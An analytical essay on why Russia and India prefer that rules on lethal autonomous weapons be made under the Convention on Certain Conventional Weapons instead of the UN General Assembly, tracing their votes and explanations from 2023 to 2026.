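# Russian and Indian opposition to autonomous weapons rules made outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

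## The two United Nations forums and the four General Assembly votes

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The operator of an ordinary armed drone chooses a target on a screen and fires, whereas the operator of LAWS launches the weapon towards an area, and its sensors and software determine what it hits and when. Countries already develop and use such weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. States have not agreed on a legal definition of LAWS, and no treaty has been written specifically for them.

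Diplomats have argued for more than a decade over whether LAWS need new rules, and two United Nations forums now deal with the question. The older talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where every decision needs consensus. Since 2023 the UN General Assembly in New York has also voted on the subject each year. Russia voted against the resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. India voted against the first, abstained on the second and supported the third. Both governments hold that the matter belongs in Geneva. The choice of forum matters mostly because the two forums take decisions differently.

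### The Convention and its expert group

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. It is a framework treaty whose main text contains general provisions, such as how a state joins, while five protocols contain the restrictions. These cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The parties added the last two protocols in 1995 and 2003, and they could add a sixth on LAWS in the same way. A state can belong to the CCW without accepting every protocol.

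The parties created the Group of Governmental Experts (the Group) in 2016 to discuss LAWS. Its members are government delegations, not independent specialists. States outside the CCW, international organisations and campaign groups may take part as observers. Between formal sessions, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held consultations on a "rolling text", a draft that his team revised as the talks went on. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) describes one such consultation, held online with observers in January 2026.

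The CCW's parties give the Group a mandate that sets out what it must produce and by when. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of organisations campaigning for a treaty, quotes the latest mandate, which ran out in 2026, as requiring the Group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Elements are material for drafting an agreement, such as a description of the weapons or a list of prohibited uses. The word "instrument" left open whether the result would be a legally binding treaty or something weaker, such as a political declaration.

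The Group held its last session under this mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 5 September, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus. According to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the agreed text defines LAWS and is a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. It imposes no obligations on states.

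The figure of 128 is the CCW's whole membership, which is consistent with its consensus rule. A decision passes without a vote if no party objects, so silent or absent delegations do not block it.

Suppose the chair proposes the sentence "The parties will begin negotiating a protocol next year," and 127 states accept it but one objects. The chair cannot put it to a vote. He can delete it, soften it until the objector accepts it (for example, to "The parties will consider whether to negotiate"), or close the meeting without a decision. In the General Assembly, the same proposal would pass by 127 votes to 1.

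Each later stage also requires consensus. The Group needs it to agree on elements, and the CCW's parties need it to open negotiations and to adopt the resulting protocol. Even continuing the talks requires it, because a mandate expires unless the parties renew it. A state that disliked the finished protocol could decline to join, but consensus also lets it prevent the others from adopting any protocol within the CCW. Defenders of the practice argue that rules made without the states that build the weapons would restrain few of those weapons.

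By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, including 66 of the 128 parties to the CCW. That would have been enough to begin negotiations by majority vote, but it had no formal effect because the CCW works by consensus. When the parties met in November to review the Convention, opposition from the United States and Russia led to what CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes as a watered-down agreement, which left open whether future measures would be binding.

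### Votes in the General Assembly

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, including more than sixty that have not joined the CCW. Each has one vote, and none has a veto. A draft resolution on disarmament goes first to the First Committee, where every member also has a seat, and the full Assembly votes on it some weeks later. It normally passes if more states vote for it than against it, regardless of abstentions. Such resolutions are recommendations and place no legal duty on any state, including those that vote in favour.

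The table gives the totals in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Year and resolution | What the Assembly asked for | First Committee | Full Assembly | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, resolution 78/241 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Against | Against |
| 2024, resolution 79/62 | Informal consultations in New York, open to all states | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Against | Abstained |
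| 2025, resolution 80/57 | Completion of the Group's set of elements, with a view to future negotiations | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | In favour in committee |
| 2026 | Not established | 163 in favour; other figures not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The roll call in the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows that only Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in voting no. India abstained along with 14 other states, including China, Iran and Israel but also Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states.

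A year later, the number of states voting no had doubled to six. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the official account of the meeting of 1 December 2025, lists them as Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution, and Israel had abstained. Six European states, including Romania, had also abstained in 2024. Only Poland abstained again, and none of the other five voted no.

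India is not listed among the opponents or abstainers in the December 2025 vote. India (2025) said in its explanation of vote, a statement of a delegation's reasons, that it had voted in favour in the First Committee. Its absence from the lists is consistent with a second vote in favour, but a state that did not vote would also be absent.

Russia voted against the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), although the UN library's catalogue entry lists Russia among the resolution's "additional sponsors". The entry takes those names from the record of the 51st plenary meeting, but the Assembly adopted the resolution at the 52nd, so the list probably belongs to a different text.

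Support in the full Assembly changed little between 2023 and 2025. Of the states that voted or abstained, 91 per cent were in favour in 2023, 90 per cent in 2024 and 93 per cent in 2025. In 2023 the number in favour fell by 12 between the committee and the full Assembly, but ten fewer states took part in the Assembly vote, which was held three days before Christmas. The make-up of the small group that voted against or abstained did change.

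The First Committee voted on 29 October 2026. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number in favour as 163, seven more than the year before. The votes against, the abstentions, the wording of the resolution and the positions of Russia and India remain unconfirmed.

The same goes for the result in the full Assembly. CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026), a Korean-language report from the Chinese state broadcaster, announced on 4 December 2026 that the Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses of technology, so voting on First Committee texts had begun by then. In 2025 the Assembly dealt with more than sixty such texts in a single day, so it may well have voted on LAWS already.

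### What the resolutions ask for and what they add

In resolution 78/241, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. Austria led the work on the 2024 and 2025 resolutions, the first of which resulted in meetings. Stop Killer Robots welcomed these in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) as the first talks to include all states. They took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, and 96 states attended. Austria (2025) told participants that the discussion was "an important bridge" between the Assembly and the work in Geneva, and suggested that states might join the CCW or follow its work as observers. Austria therefore does not seem to have been trying to end the Geneva talks.

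In 2025 the Assembly turned back towards the CCW talks in Geneva, calling on the convention's parties to work towards completing the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". It also encouraged states to hold further exchanges, but did not specify where or in what form. The Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls for a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some LAWS and regulate the rest, but noting these calls did not commit it to any action.

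In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiating, and regretted that it arranged no further consultations. The campaign wants a treaty quickly and judges each resolution by that standard, but it is right about the content, since none of the resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025 opens treaty negotiations.

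The General Assembly can convene treaty negotiations itself. In December 2016 it decided to hold a conference to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, and the conference adopted a treaty in July 2017. None of the Assembly's resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons systems from 2023 to 2025 convenes such a conference. It is unconfirmed whether the 2026 text does.

The resolutions widen the subject beyond international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and is the CCW's main concern. The Convention's full title refers to weapons that are "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". Under humanitarian law, an attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military gain. Applied to LAWS, these duties raise questions about particular attacks, such as whether the software can recognise a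 soldier who is surrendering, or whether a commander can foresee what the weapon will strike.

In 2023 the Assembly also expressed concern about an emerging arms race, harm to regional and international stability, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons to non-state actors. By 2025 it had added miscalculation, the escalation of conflicts, worse humanitarian crises, and the spread of the weapons to "unauthorized recipients".

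These dangers can arise even if every attack is lawful under humanitarian law. Even if a weapon never struck a civilian, a government that could send it across a border without risking its own soldiers might go to war more readily, its neighbours might buy the same weapon in response, and an armed group might get hold of one. Rules to deal with such risks would have to apply in peacetime and cover who may build, sell or deploy the weapons.

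The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that international human rights law applies to these weapons alongside humanitarian law. Human rights law also governs the use of force outside armed conflict, for instance by police or border guards.

The separate votes on individual paragraphs partly show how far states accept this. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records that the United States, Iran and Russia requested votes on the resolution or parts of it. In the full Assembly, the paragraph on international law passed by 147 votes to none, with nine abstentions. The opening paragraph, which only recalls the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, drew one vote against. The third operative paragraph met the most resistance of those voted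 on separately, with 138 in favour, 5 against and 14 abstaining. Operative paragraphs set out the Assembly's position and requests.

A wider list of dangers does not by itself settle which forum should deal with them. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers forbids states to transfer such weapons to anyone, including non-state groups, so a protocol on LAWS could in principle restrict their spread in a similar way. It would be harder to address a loss of stability or a lower threshold for war in a protocol of that type, and any party to the CCW could object to the attempt.

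## Russia's case for the CCW as the only forum

Russia opposed binding rules on LAWS two years before the General Assembly first voted on the subject. In *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), a working paper for the Geneva talks, Russia rejected both a legally binding instrument and a moratorium on developing and using the weapons. It considered it premature even to discuss negotiating rules of conduct. It also described the CCW as "an optimal forum" and said that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

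Russia's language about the forum hardened once the Assembly took up the subject. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the official record, shows that the Russian delegate called the Group "the only and best forum" before the vote in November 2023. Russia's 2024 submission to the Secretary-General used a milder phrase, "the best suited". By November 2024, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), which explained Russia's second vote against, called the CCW "the only optimal" platform. Russia repeated much of this in a CCW working paper later that month and in a paper on military AI in June 2026. "Only" has never been quite literal, since the 2021 paper left export controls to the bodies that already deal with them.

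Russia claims in these documents that LAWS should be discussed only in the CCW, that talks in New York harm the Group, and that binding rules are premature or unnecessary. A government can accept one of these claims without the others. The Chinese Foreign Ministry also considers the CCW the most appropriate forum, yet supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". The United States told the First Committee in 2023 that it opposed a parallel process and that the time was not right for treaty negotiations, but then voted for the resolution.

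### Balance and membership

Russia values the CCW because, in its view, the Group balances humanitarian concerns against the legitimate defence interests of states. The Russian Federation (2024) acknowledged in its November working paper that consensus produces this balance. A country that relies on a weapon can refuse a rule it considers too burdensome, so any rule the parties adopt has the consent of the countries it would affect most.

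A state can use the same veto to block a reasonable new rule. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that such a system is "vulnerable to strategic exploitation" because anyone who withholds agreement gains disproportionate leverage (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons*).

Russia answers by citing the Convention's record. In the November 2024 paper, it credited the CCW with a "real ability to respond to humanitarian threats" and with adapting well to changes in warfare. But in the same paper it opposed revising the protocol on incendiary weapons, or even setting aside time to discuss it. It was reluctant to resume expert work on mines other than anti-personnel mines, and it held that the use of explosive weapons in populated areas lay outside the Convention's scope. It did support more work on improvised explosive devices.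 Russia may have had good reasons in each case, but the parties have not added a protocol since 2003, and they probably could not adapt the Convention much if one of them objects this often.

Russia also says that the other parties share its view of the forum. It cites the eleven guiding principles on LAWS, which the parties adopted by consensus in 2019, and the outcome document of their 2021 review conference. The relevant principle calls the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject, which endorses the CCW but does not rule out other forums.

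Russia has a stronger case when it says that the states developing the technology take part in the CCW. The United States, China, India, Israel and Russia all belong to it. Iran, which exports attack drones, and North Korea do not, though either could attend as an observer.

The bigger gap in the Convention's membership is among countries that are more likely to face these weapons than to build them. More than sixty UN members are outside the Convention. Russia replies that the Group's rules of procedure let them participate, and it urges them to join. They can speak as observers, but consensus requires only the parties' agreement, so they have no formal say in the result.

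The 2024 UN General Assembly resolution encouraged all UN members to attend the Group as observers and to consider joining the Convention, so its sponsors did not reject Russia's remedy. Russia's own support for an open Group looked weaker in November 2026, when, according to Løvold, it refused to accept CCW meeting agendas unless the parties restricted when observers could speak.

### The charge that New York undermines Geneva

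Russia said in 2023 that the first resolution showed an intention to move the subject to the UN, although the Assembly was asking only for a report. A year later, the Russian Foreign Ministry accused the sponsors of opening a parallel track "under the pretext of ensuring inclusivity". It saw no "added value" in two days of informal talks because, it said, the Group already covered all the issues. It also warned, without explaining how, that an alternative venue could make it harder to bring the parties' positions together. Presumably a government that hopes for a better result in New York has less reason to compromise in Geneva, and small delegations can follow only so many meetings.

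Russia also objected to the terminology of the 2024 text, which switches between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems". It feared that this would create legal uncertainty and hinder the Group's search for a common description. The complaint has some merit, because without the word "lethal" the phrase could include a system designed to destroy only equipment.

Russia named the ten paragraphs it had voted against in 2024, so its objections can be compared with the text. In the table, PP means a preambular paragraph, which gives background, and OP means an operative paragraph. The First Committee votes come from Reaching Critical Will and are listed in the order for, against, abstaining.

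| Paragraph | Content | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| PP1 | Recalls resolution 78/241 | 146–1–9 |
| PP9 | Notes a Human Rights Council resolution on new military technologies | 146–2–7 |
| PP10 | Acknowledges conferences led by states, including a South Korean summit on responsible military AI | 147–5–5 |
| PP13 | Notes the Secretary-General's calls for a legally binding instrument | 135–2–19 |
| OP7 | Convenes informal consultations in 2025 | 133–3–19 |
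| OP8 | Invites the Group's chair to brief them | 134–3–18 |
| OP9 | Sets them in New York for two days, open to all states and to civil society | 131–4–20 |
| OP10 | Asks the Secretary-General to support them | 135–3–18 |
| OP11 | Asks that they follow a meeting of the Group, if possible | 134–3–18 |
| OP12 | Puts LAWS on the Assembly's agenda for the next year | 144–2–9 |

Seven of the ten paragraphs concern the General Assembly's own work on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Five are about the consultations, one is about the agenda item, and the first preambular paragraph (PP1) recalls the resolution that began this work. Russia cast the only vote against PP1. The other three paragraphs touch on human rights, conferences outside the UN and a possible treaty.

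Russia gave no reason in 2024 for opposing the paragraph on conferences, but it gave one in its June 2026 paper, where it called the summits on responsible military AI "destructive" because a narrow circle of countries agrees on standards and then presents them to everyone else. Iran had made a similar complaint in 2023 about an event that excluded some states.

Russia abstained on the other paragraphs put to a separate vote. One affirmed that human rights law applies to the weapons, and another listed the dangers to international stability. Russia criticised both themes in its speech. The committee held no separate votes on the paragraphs that asked states to support the Group and asked the Group to finish its work. In 2024, then, Russia seems to have objected more to the venue than to the description of the problem.

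However, the venue cannot fully explain Russia's opposition. Russia also voted against the 2025 resolution, which shifted the focus back to the CCW talks in Geneva. The resolution left room for further exchanges elsewhere, which may have worried Russia. But in it the UN General Assembly also looked ahead to negotiations, which Russia had opposed since 2021.

The sponsors had tried to protect the Group in the paragraphs that Russia opposed. OP7 required the consultations to be held "in full complementarity with" the Group and to support its mandate. The consultations were to take up proposals that the Group might not have discussed in detail, and the timing in OP11 would allow them to build on the Group's latest session.

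In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, thanked the UN for the opportunity to brief the May 2025 consultations, which suggests that he did not see them as a rival to the Group. The programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions. Participants also discussed the Secretary-General's 2024 report, reproduced in WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), which covered potential benefits as well as concerns.

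Whether the meeting added anything depends on what one thinks the subject includes. Stop Killer Robots had argued beforehand that it would make room for ethics and human rights, which were not the main focus in Geneva. Russia said that the Group covered everything, but the aspects it named were legal, technical and military. It already considered the attention to ethics and human rights excessive, so it saw no gain in giving them more time.

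The 96 states that attended were just under half of the UN's members and fewer than the parties to the CCW. That turnout shows real interest, but the case for including everyone depends on how many of the 96 came from outside the Convention, which cannot be worked out from the total. UNODA posted statements by Iran, Germany, Austria and others, but none by Russia.

Russia was right that many supporters of the New York talks wanted more than an exchange of views. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official who helped to steer the resolution, regretted that it authorised only two days of talks. He told Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, that the Group in Geneva had to progress to treaty negotiations and that supporters also needed to "generate momentum" for regulation elsewhere, including in the Assembly. Stop Killer Robots went further and called for a forum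 "accessible to all and blockable by none", which would end the veto that Russia values.

There is little sign that the consultations did the damage Russia had predicted. Five months later, Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, again called moving the subject to the UN counterproductive, but he cited no harm from the May meeting and welcomed the Group's "substantive work". In September 2026 the Group agreed on a text by consensus. This does not prove that the New York talks helped, and a longer or more ambitious series might have had a different effect.

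### Premature or unnecessary

Russia argues both that binding rules would be premature and that they are unnecessary because existing law is enough. Under the first objection, rules might be justified later, when states agree on terms or understand the technology better, but the second would still apply then.

International humanitarian law applies to every weapon, and Russia holds that it covers LAWS in full and does not need to be modernised for them. In its 2024 submission, Russia listed what the law already prohibits, including indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks and attacks without precautions to protect civilians. The official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use remains responsible. For example, if a commander sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market to destroy one truck and the expected civilian deaths are excessive, the order is illegal even if software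 chooses when to fire.

Russia also relies on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Russia points out that the article does not prescribe how to conduct the review or require states to publish the result, and regards this flexibility as an advantage. It is a weakness for neighbouring countries, which cannot tell how thorough the review was. The United States, India and Israel are not parties to the protocol. Russia proposes that more states join the protocol and that those with reservations withdraw them.

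It is harder to say what existing law requires when a machine selects the target. In March 2023 the United States and six allies proposed draft articles to clarify how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, although the United States did not want to negotiate a treaty at that point. Russia is willing to discuss how existing law applies, but it will not accept the phrase "meaningful human control", which many treaty supporters use for the human involvement they want to require. Russia considers the phrase political and without a general basis in law.

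Yet Russia calls human control an important restraint and says that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon. The measures it lists are much the same as those a treaty could contain, and include limits on the types of target, the duration of an operation and the area it covers.

The main disagreement is over who sets the limits. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. One army could then restrict a weapon to half an hour over a single airfield, while another let it search a whole province for two days, and both could claim to have kept it under human control. Unlike anything in Russia's list, a binding rule could set a common limit, and other states could object when an army exceeded it.

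Russia also said in 2021, 2023 and 2024, in almost identical words, that the principles of humanity, the dictates of public conscience and human rights cannot be the "sole" sufficient ground for restricting a type of weapon. The first two phrases come from the Martens clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the clause, people in war remain protected by those principles even where no treaty covers their case. The CCW's preamble repeats the clause.

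As worded, Russia's claim is only that public revulsion is not enough to ban a weapon. Someone could accept that and still give revulsion some weight alongside other reasons. The Assembly's resolutions also refer to arms races, miscalculation and proliferation, so they do not rest on conscience alone. By June 2026 Russia had taken a stronger position on military AI, calling it counterproductive to bring ethics and human rights law into the discussion at all.

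Russia argues that restrictions are premature, mainly because states cannot sensibly restrict a category of weapon before they agree on what belongs to it. In 2024 it proposed defining an autonomous weapon as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" intended for missions "without any involvement of the operator". It wanted to keep existing highly automated systems out of any special category that would call for immediate restrictions.

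Russia's definition is narrow. Many people would call a drone an autonomous weapon if it searched ten square kilometres and attacked any tank it recognised, even if a soldier was watching and could call it off. Russia's definition might exclude this drone because of the soldier's role, and the exception for ordnance might also exclude it if it destroys itself on impact. Rules for LAWS based on this definition would affect few of the weapons that armies now use.

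Negotiators can also settle definitions while they write a treaty, and Russia has worked that way on another subject. The United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts* records that on the day Russia voted against the 2024 LAWS resolution in committee, the First Committee approved a text urging early work on a Russian and Chinese draft treaty against weapons in space. Russia co-sponsored that text, and the draft treaty already included definitions when Russia and China first presented it in 2008.

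Russia's other reason for waiting is that restrictions could hold back useful technology. It says that LAWS can outperform human operators and reduce accidental attacks on civilians, because machines do not suffer from stress or fatigue. That is possible, and the Assembly acknowledged in 2024 that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances. In 2023, Russia cited presentations in the Group that used "concrete examples" from defence, counter-terrorism and mine clearance, but it gave no figures on errors or casualties.

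Those examples also make it harder to argue that the subject is too new to regulate. If the performance of such weapons is already good enough to cite in their favour, the weapons exist and states can regulate them. Russia can reply that the systems now in service are only highly automated, but their performance would then be weak evidence about fully autonomous ones.

Supporters of a treaty have to be careful with the same distinction. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots as saying that armies already use the technology behind autonomous weapons in combat, including "AI in the targeting cycle". Software that recommends a target to an officer is part of that cycle, but it is not a weapon that attacks without further human action. Reports about such software, including some of those from Gaza, show armies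 handing over parts of the decision while governments debate the terms, but they do not show that LAWS are in use.

The Group's September 2026 text defined LAWS, which removed at least part of Russia's reason for waiting. Two months later, Løvold reports, Russia still would not accept the word "negotiate" in Geneva.

### Why Russia rejects two other UN forums

Russia's June 2026 paper covers military AI in general, from logistics and intelligence analysis to weapons. Russia wrote it for discussions that the Assembly had convened through a 2025 resolution, which Russia opposed. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the Assembly planned a three-day exchange of views and asked for a summary.

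Russia prefers to discuss military AI in general at the UN Disarmament Commission, a body of all UN members that meets in New York and adopts recommendations by consensus. It prefers to discuss questions that overlap with LAWS in the Group, and it wanted the Group to continue under a new mandate after 2026. It warned against duplicating discussions in the two bodies.

In the paper, Russia also rejects the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body of 65 states that negotiates treaties. It argues that the Conference has long failed to make progress on its programme of work and that a new item would make this worse. That description is reasonable, but the Conference works by consensus, as the CCW does, and disagreement among its members has kept it from negotiating for decades. Russia treats consensus as the chief merit of the CCW without considering that it could lead to the same paralysis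 there.

Russia also opposes a new open-ended working group, which the Assembly could create and any UN member could join. States would first have to negotiate how the group would operate, and the UN would have to pay for it during a liquidity crisis. These burdens are real, but modest given how important Russia says the subject is.

Russia recommends the Disarmament Commission, so it evidently does not object to New York or to universal membership as such. The Commission can only make recommendations, and Russia describes the Group's mandate as one for discussion. Russia can also block a decision in either body. A new working group would be less predictable, because a majority in the Assembly could write its mandate and instruct it to negotiate.

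## India's change from a vote against in 2023 to a vote in favour in 2025

Like Russia, India prefers the CCW, but it has opposed the General Assembly's resolutions less consistently. India gave much the same reasons for this preference in 2023, 2024 and 2025, while its votes and the resolutions changed.

### The vote against in 2023

India raised three objections when it explained its vote in November 2023, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the committee meeting. It said that new mandates outside the CCW would duplicate effort and resources. It wanted to keep the emphasis on the word "lethal", whereas most of the resolution referred only to autonomous weapons systems. It also objected to references to concepts that states had not agreed on, such as "regional stability".

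India's preference for the CCW cannot by itself explain its vote against. The United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Poland told the same meeting that the CCW was the best place for the subject, and all five voted in favour. China and Israel agreed with India about both the forum and the word "lethal", but abstained.

In the votes on separate paragraphs, India cast the only vote against affirming that international law, including human rights law, applies to the weapons, and the only vote against the paragraph on arms races, stability and proliferation. It also joined Russia, Belarus, Mali and North Korea in opposing a reference to a Human Rights Council resolution. But it supported a paragraph acknowledging that military uses of AI and autonomy raise serious concerns, including ethical ones.

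In 2023, India abstained on three separate paragraphs about the Assembly's own work, which asked the Secretary-General for a report, invited campaign groups and others to contribute, and placed LAWS on the next year's agenda. Russia voted against the last two. India therefore seems to have objected more to how the Assembly described the problem than to its taking up the subject.

India did not explain its objection to "regional stability", but its statement on another resolution suggests a reason. India called the idea of preserving a regional balance in defence capabilities "both unrealistic and unacceptable", because states' security concerns extend beyond narrowly defined regions (Permanent Mission of India, *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee*, 2024). If the countries of South Asia agreed to hold similar numbers of armed drones, for example, India could have only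 about as many as Pakistan, while China, with which India also has a disputed border, would remain free to build more.

India still feels strongly about regional arms control. In November 2026, 180 states supported a draft on the subject from Pakistan and Belarus, and only India and Israel opposed it (The New Indian Express, *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control*, 2026). A mention of regional stability in a resolution on LAWS does not commit any state to a balance of forces, but India may have seen it as a step towards one.

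### The abstention in 2024

India still had objections a year later. In *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (Permanent Mission of India, 2024), it said it had voted against the paragraph on the dangers of the weapons because of "contentious concepts", which it did not name. It also voted against the paragraph on human rights law and international criminal law because it considered neither subject a matter for the First Committee. It abstained on two of the paragraphs convening consultations in New York, which it regarded as a parallel process.

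The wording of the 2024 resolution does not explain why India moved from a vote against to an abstention. In it, the UN General Assembly convened the New York talks and reaffirmed its own role in international peace and security, citing its "near universal membership". Both steps took the text further from India's position on which forum should handle the issue. India may have been uncomfortable voting no in committee in 2023 alongside only Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger, but it did not give this as a reason.

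### The vote in favour in 2025

The change in 2025 is easier to explain. In *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2025), India's Permanent Mission acknowledged the sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns". It did not say which concerns the sponsors had met, but a comparison of the texts suggests they met at least two.

The UN General Assembly's 2023 resolution expressed concern about the effect of autonomous weapons on "global security and regional and international stability". The 2025 version, which Stop Killer Robots quotes, referred instead to "international peace and security". It kept the warnings about arms races and armed groups but dropped the mention of regional stability. India mentioned no objection to this paragraph in 2025.

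The Assembly's turn back towards Geneva that year also largely met India's complaint about parallel processes.

A third change may have helped win India's vote. The draft that India supported in the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that they cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law, which Resolution 78/241 had not done. The Group had agreed on a very similar conclusion in 2023, and India wanted other states to build on it.

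| Subject | India in 2023 | India in 2024 | India in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights law | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Dangers to security and stability | Against | Against | No objection mentioned |
| UN work outside the CCW | Abstained on the report | Abstained on two paragraphs about consultations | No consultations to vote on |
| Whole resolution, in committee | Against | Abstained | In favour |

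The sponsors did not meet all of India's concerns. The 2025 text still uses "autonomous weapons systems" without the word "lethal", and it still affirms that human rights law applies. India abstained on the human rights paragraph and did not mention the terminology. India had therefore become more willing to accept a text it partly disagreed with.

These changes also did not persuade every state that preferred the Geneva talks, since the United States and Israel voted against the same resolution. India's vote in October 2026 and its explanation remain unconfirmed.

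### India's view of the forum and of a binding instrument

India's defence of the CCW hardly changed across its three explanations of vote. Each time, it called the Convention the appropriate forum, arguing that states there can balance military necessity against humanitarian aims. A rule that balances the two might let a warship's defences fire automatically at incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for an officer to approve each shot, but forbid an army from using an equally autonomous weapon in a town.

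In 2024 and 2025 India added that the Group was already addressing "the full range of challenges and concerns". Whether that is true depends partly on what India counts as a concern. It had asked the Assembly to leave out contentious concepts, including regional stability. A government that fears an arms race with its neighbours might well find the Group's agenda incomplete.

India made its fullest statement on the subject in a submission of 24 May 2024, which the UN General Assembly published with the Secretary-General's report. India neither supported nor opposed a legally binding instrument. It asked the Group to include the Group's earlier agreements in the elements of "any possible instrument", without deciding the type of instrument in advance. It gave priority to definitions and rejected "parallel sets of rules".

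India wanted to preserve the Group's earlier agreements, including its 2023 conclusion that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. This conclusion is much weaker than a fixed rule because "when necessary" lets each government decide whether it needs any limit.

India has been more specific in Geneva, where its Permanent Mission said in one statement to the Group that India favoured legally binding arms control instruments in principle, but that states had to do much more work before they could usefully negotiate one on LAWS. India was willing to support a "politically binding instrument" based on the Group's guiding principles. Governments would publicly commit to such a document, but it would have no legal force.

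India could vote for the 2025 resolution, which looks ahead to "future negotiations", without abandoning this position. In its explanation of vote, India stressed that the Group was drafting elements by consensus and "without prejudging" the nature of the instrument, so the negotiations it endorsed could still produce a political declaration.

India accepts some UN discussion of military technology outside the CCW. In 2025 it also voted for the resolution on military AI, which Klare reports the United States and Russia opposed. NDTV reports that India took part in a UN session on the subject in June 2026 and held an event in Geneva that month to present its own framework for "trustworthy AI in defence". India's complaint about duplication therefore seems specific to LAWS, for which the CCW already had an expert group.

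### Human rights law in armed conflict

In its explanations of vote on LAWS, India said only that human rights law was not a matter for the First Committee. It went further in November 2025, when it explained its vote on military AI. *India's Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING)* (Permanent Mission of India, 2025) states that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that India does not accept obligations under human rights law there. India expressly applied this position to emerging technologies, including military AI, and abstained on two paragraphs of a resolution it otherwise supported.

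Humanitarian law and human rights law can lead to different results. Humanitarian law generally allows a soldier to shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep in a barracks. Under human rights law, police may intentionally kill someone only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and the state must investigate afterwards. A weapon that attacks anyone in enemy uniform might be lawful on a battlefield, but it could hardly meet the police standard, because it would attack even when an arrest was possible.

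The International Court of Justice took a different view from India's in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, holding that the right to life under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which India has joined, still applies in wartime, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. If the court is right, human rights law would add little to the rules on whom an autonomous weapon may attack in battle. It could add more after an attack, for example by giving a victim's family a stronger claim to an investigation or a remedy.

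India's statement is limited to armed conflict, so it does not rule out applying human rights law to an autonomous gun guarding a border in peacetime or to an armed police drone. The CCW applies to armed conflict, so a protocol on LAWS would probably not cover those uses.

### Security and technology

India did not name China or Pakistan in its explanations of vote on LAWS or in its 2024 submission, where it said only that states "inhabit differing security realities". Indian analysts put more weight on security. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from MP-IDSA, a research institute funded by India's defence ministry, links the country's preference for flexible, voluntary commitments to its "unique security considerations".

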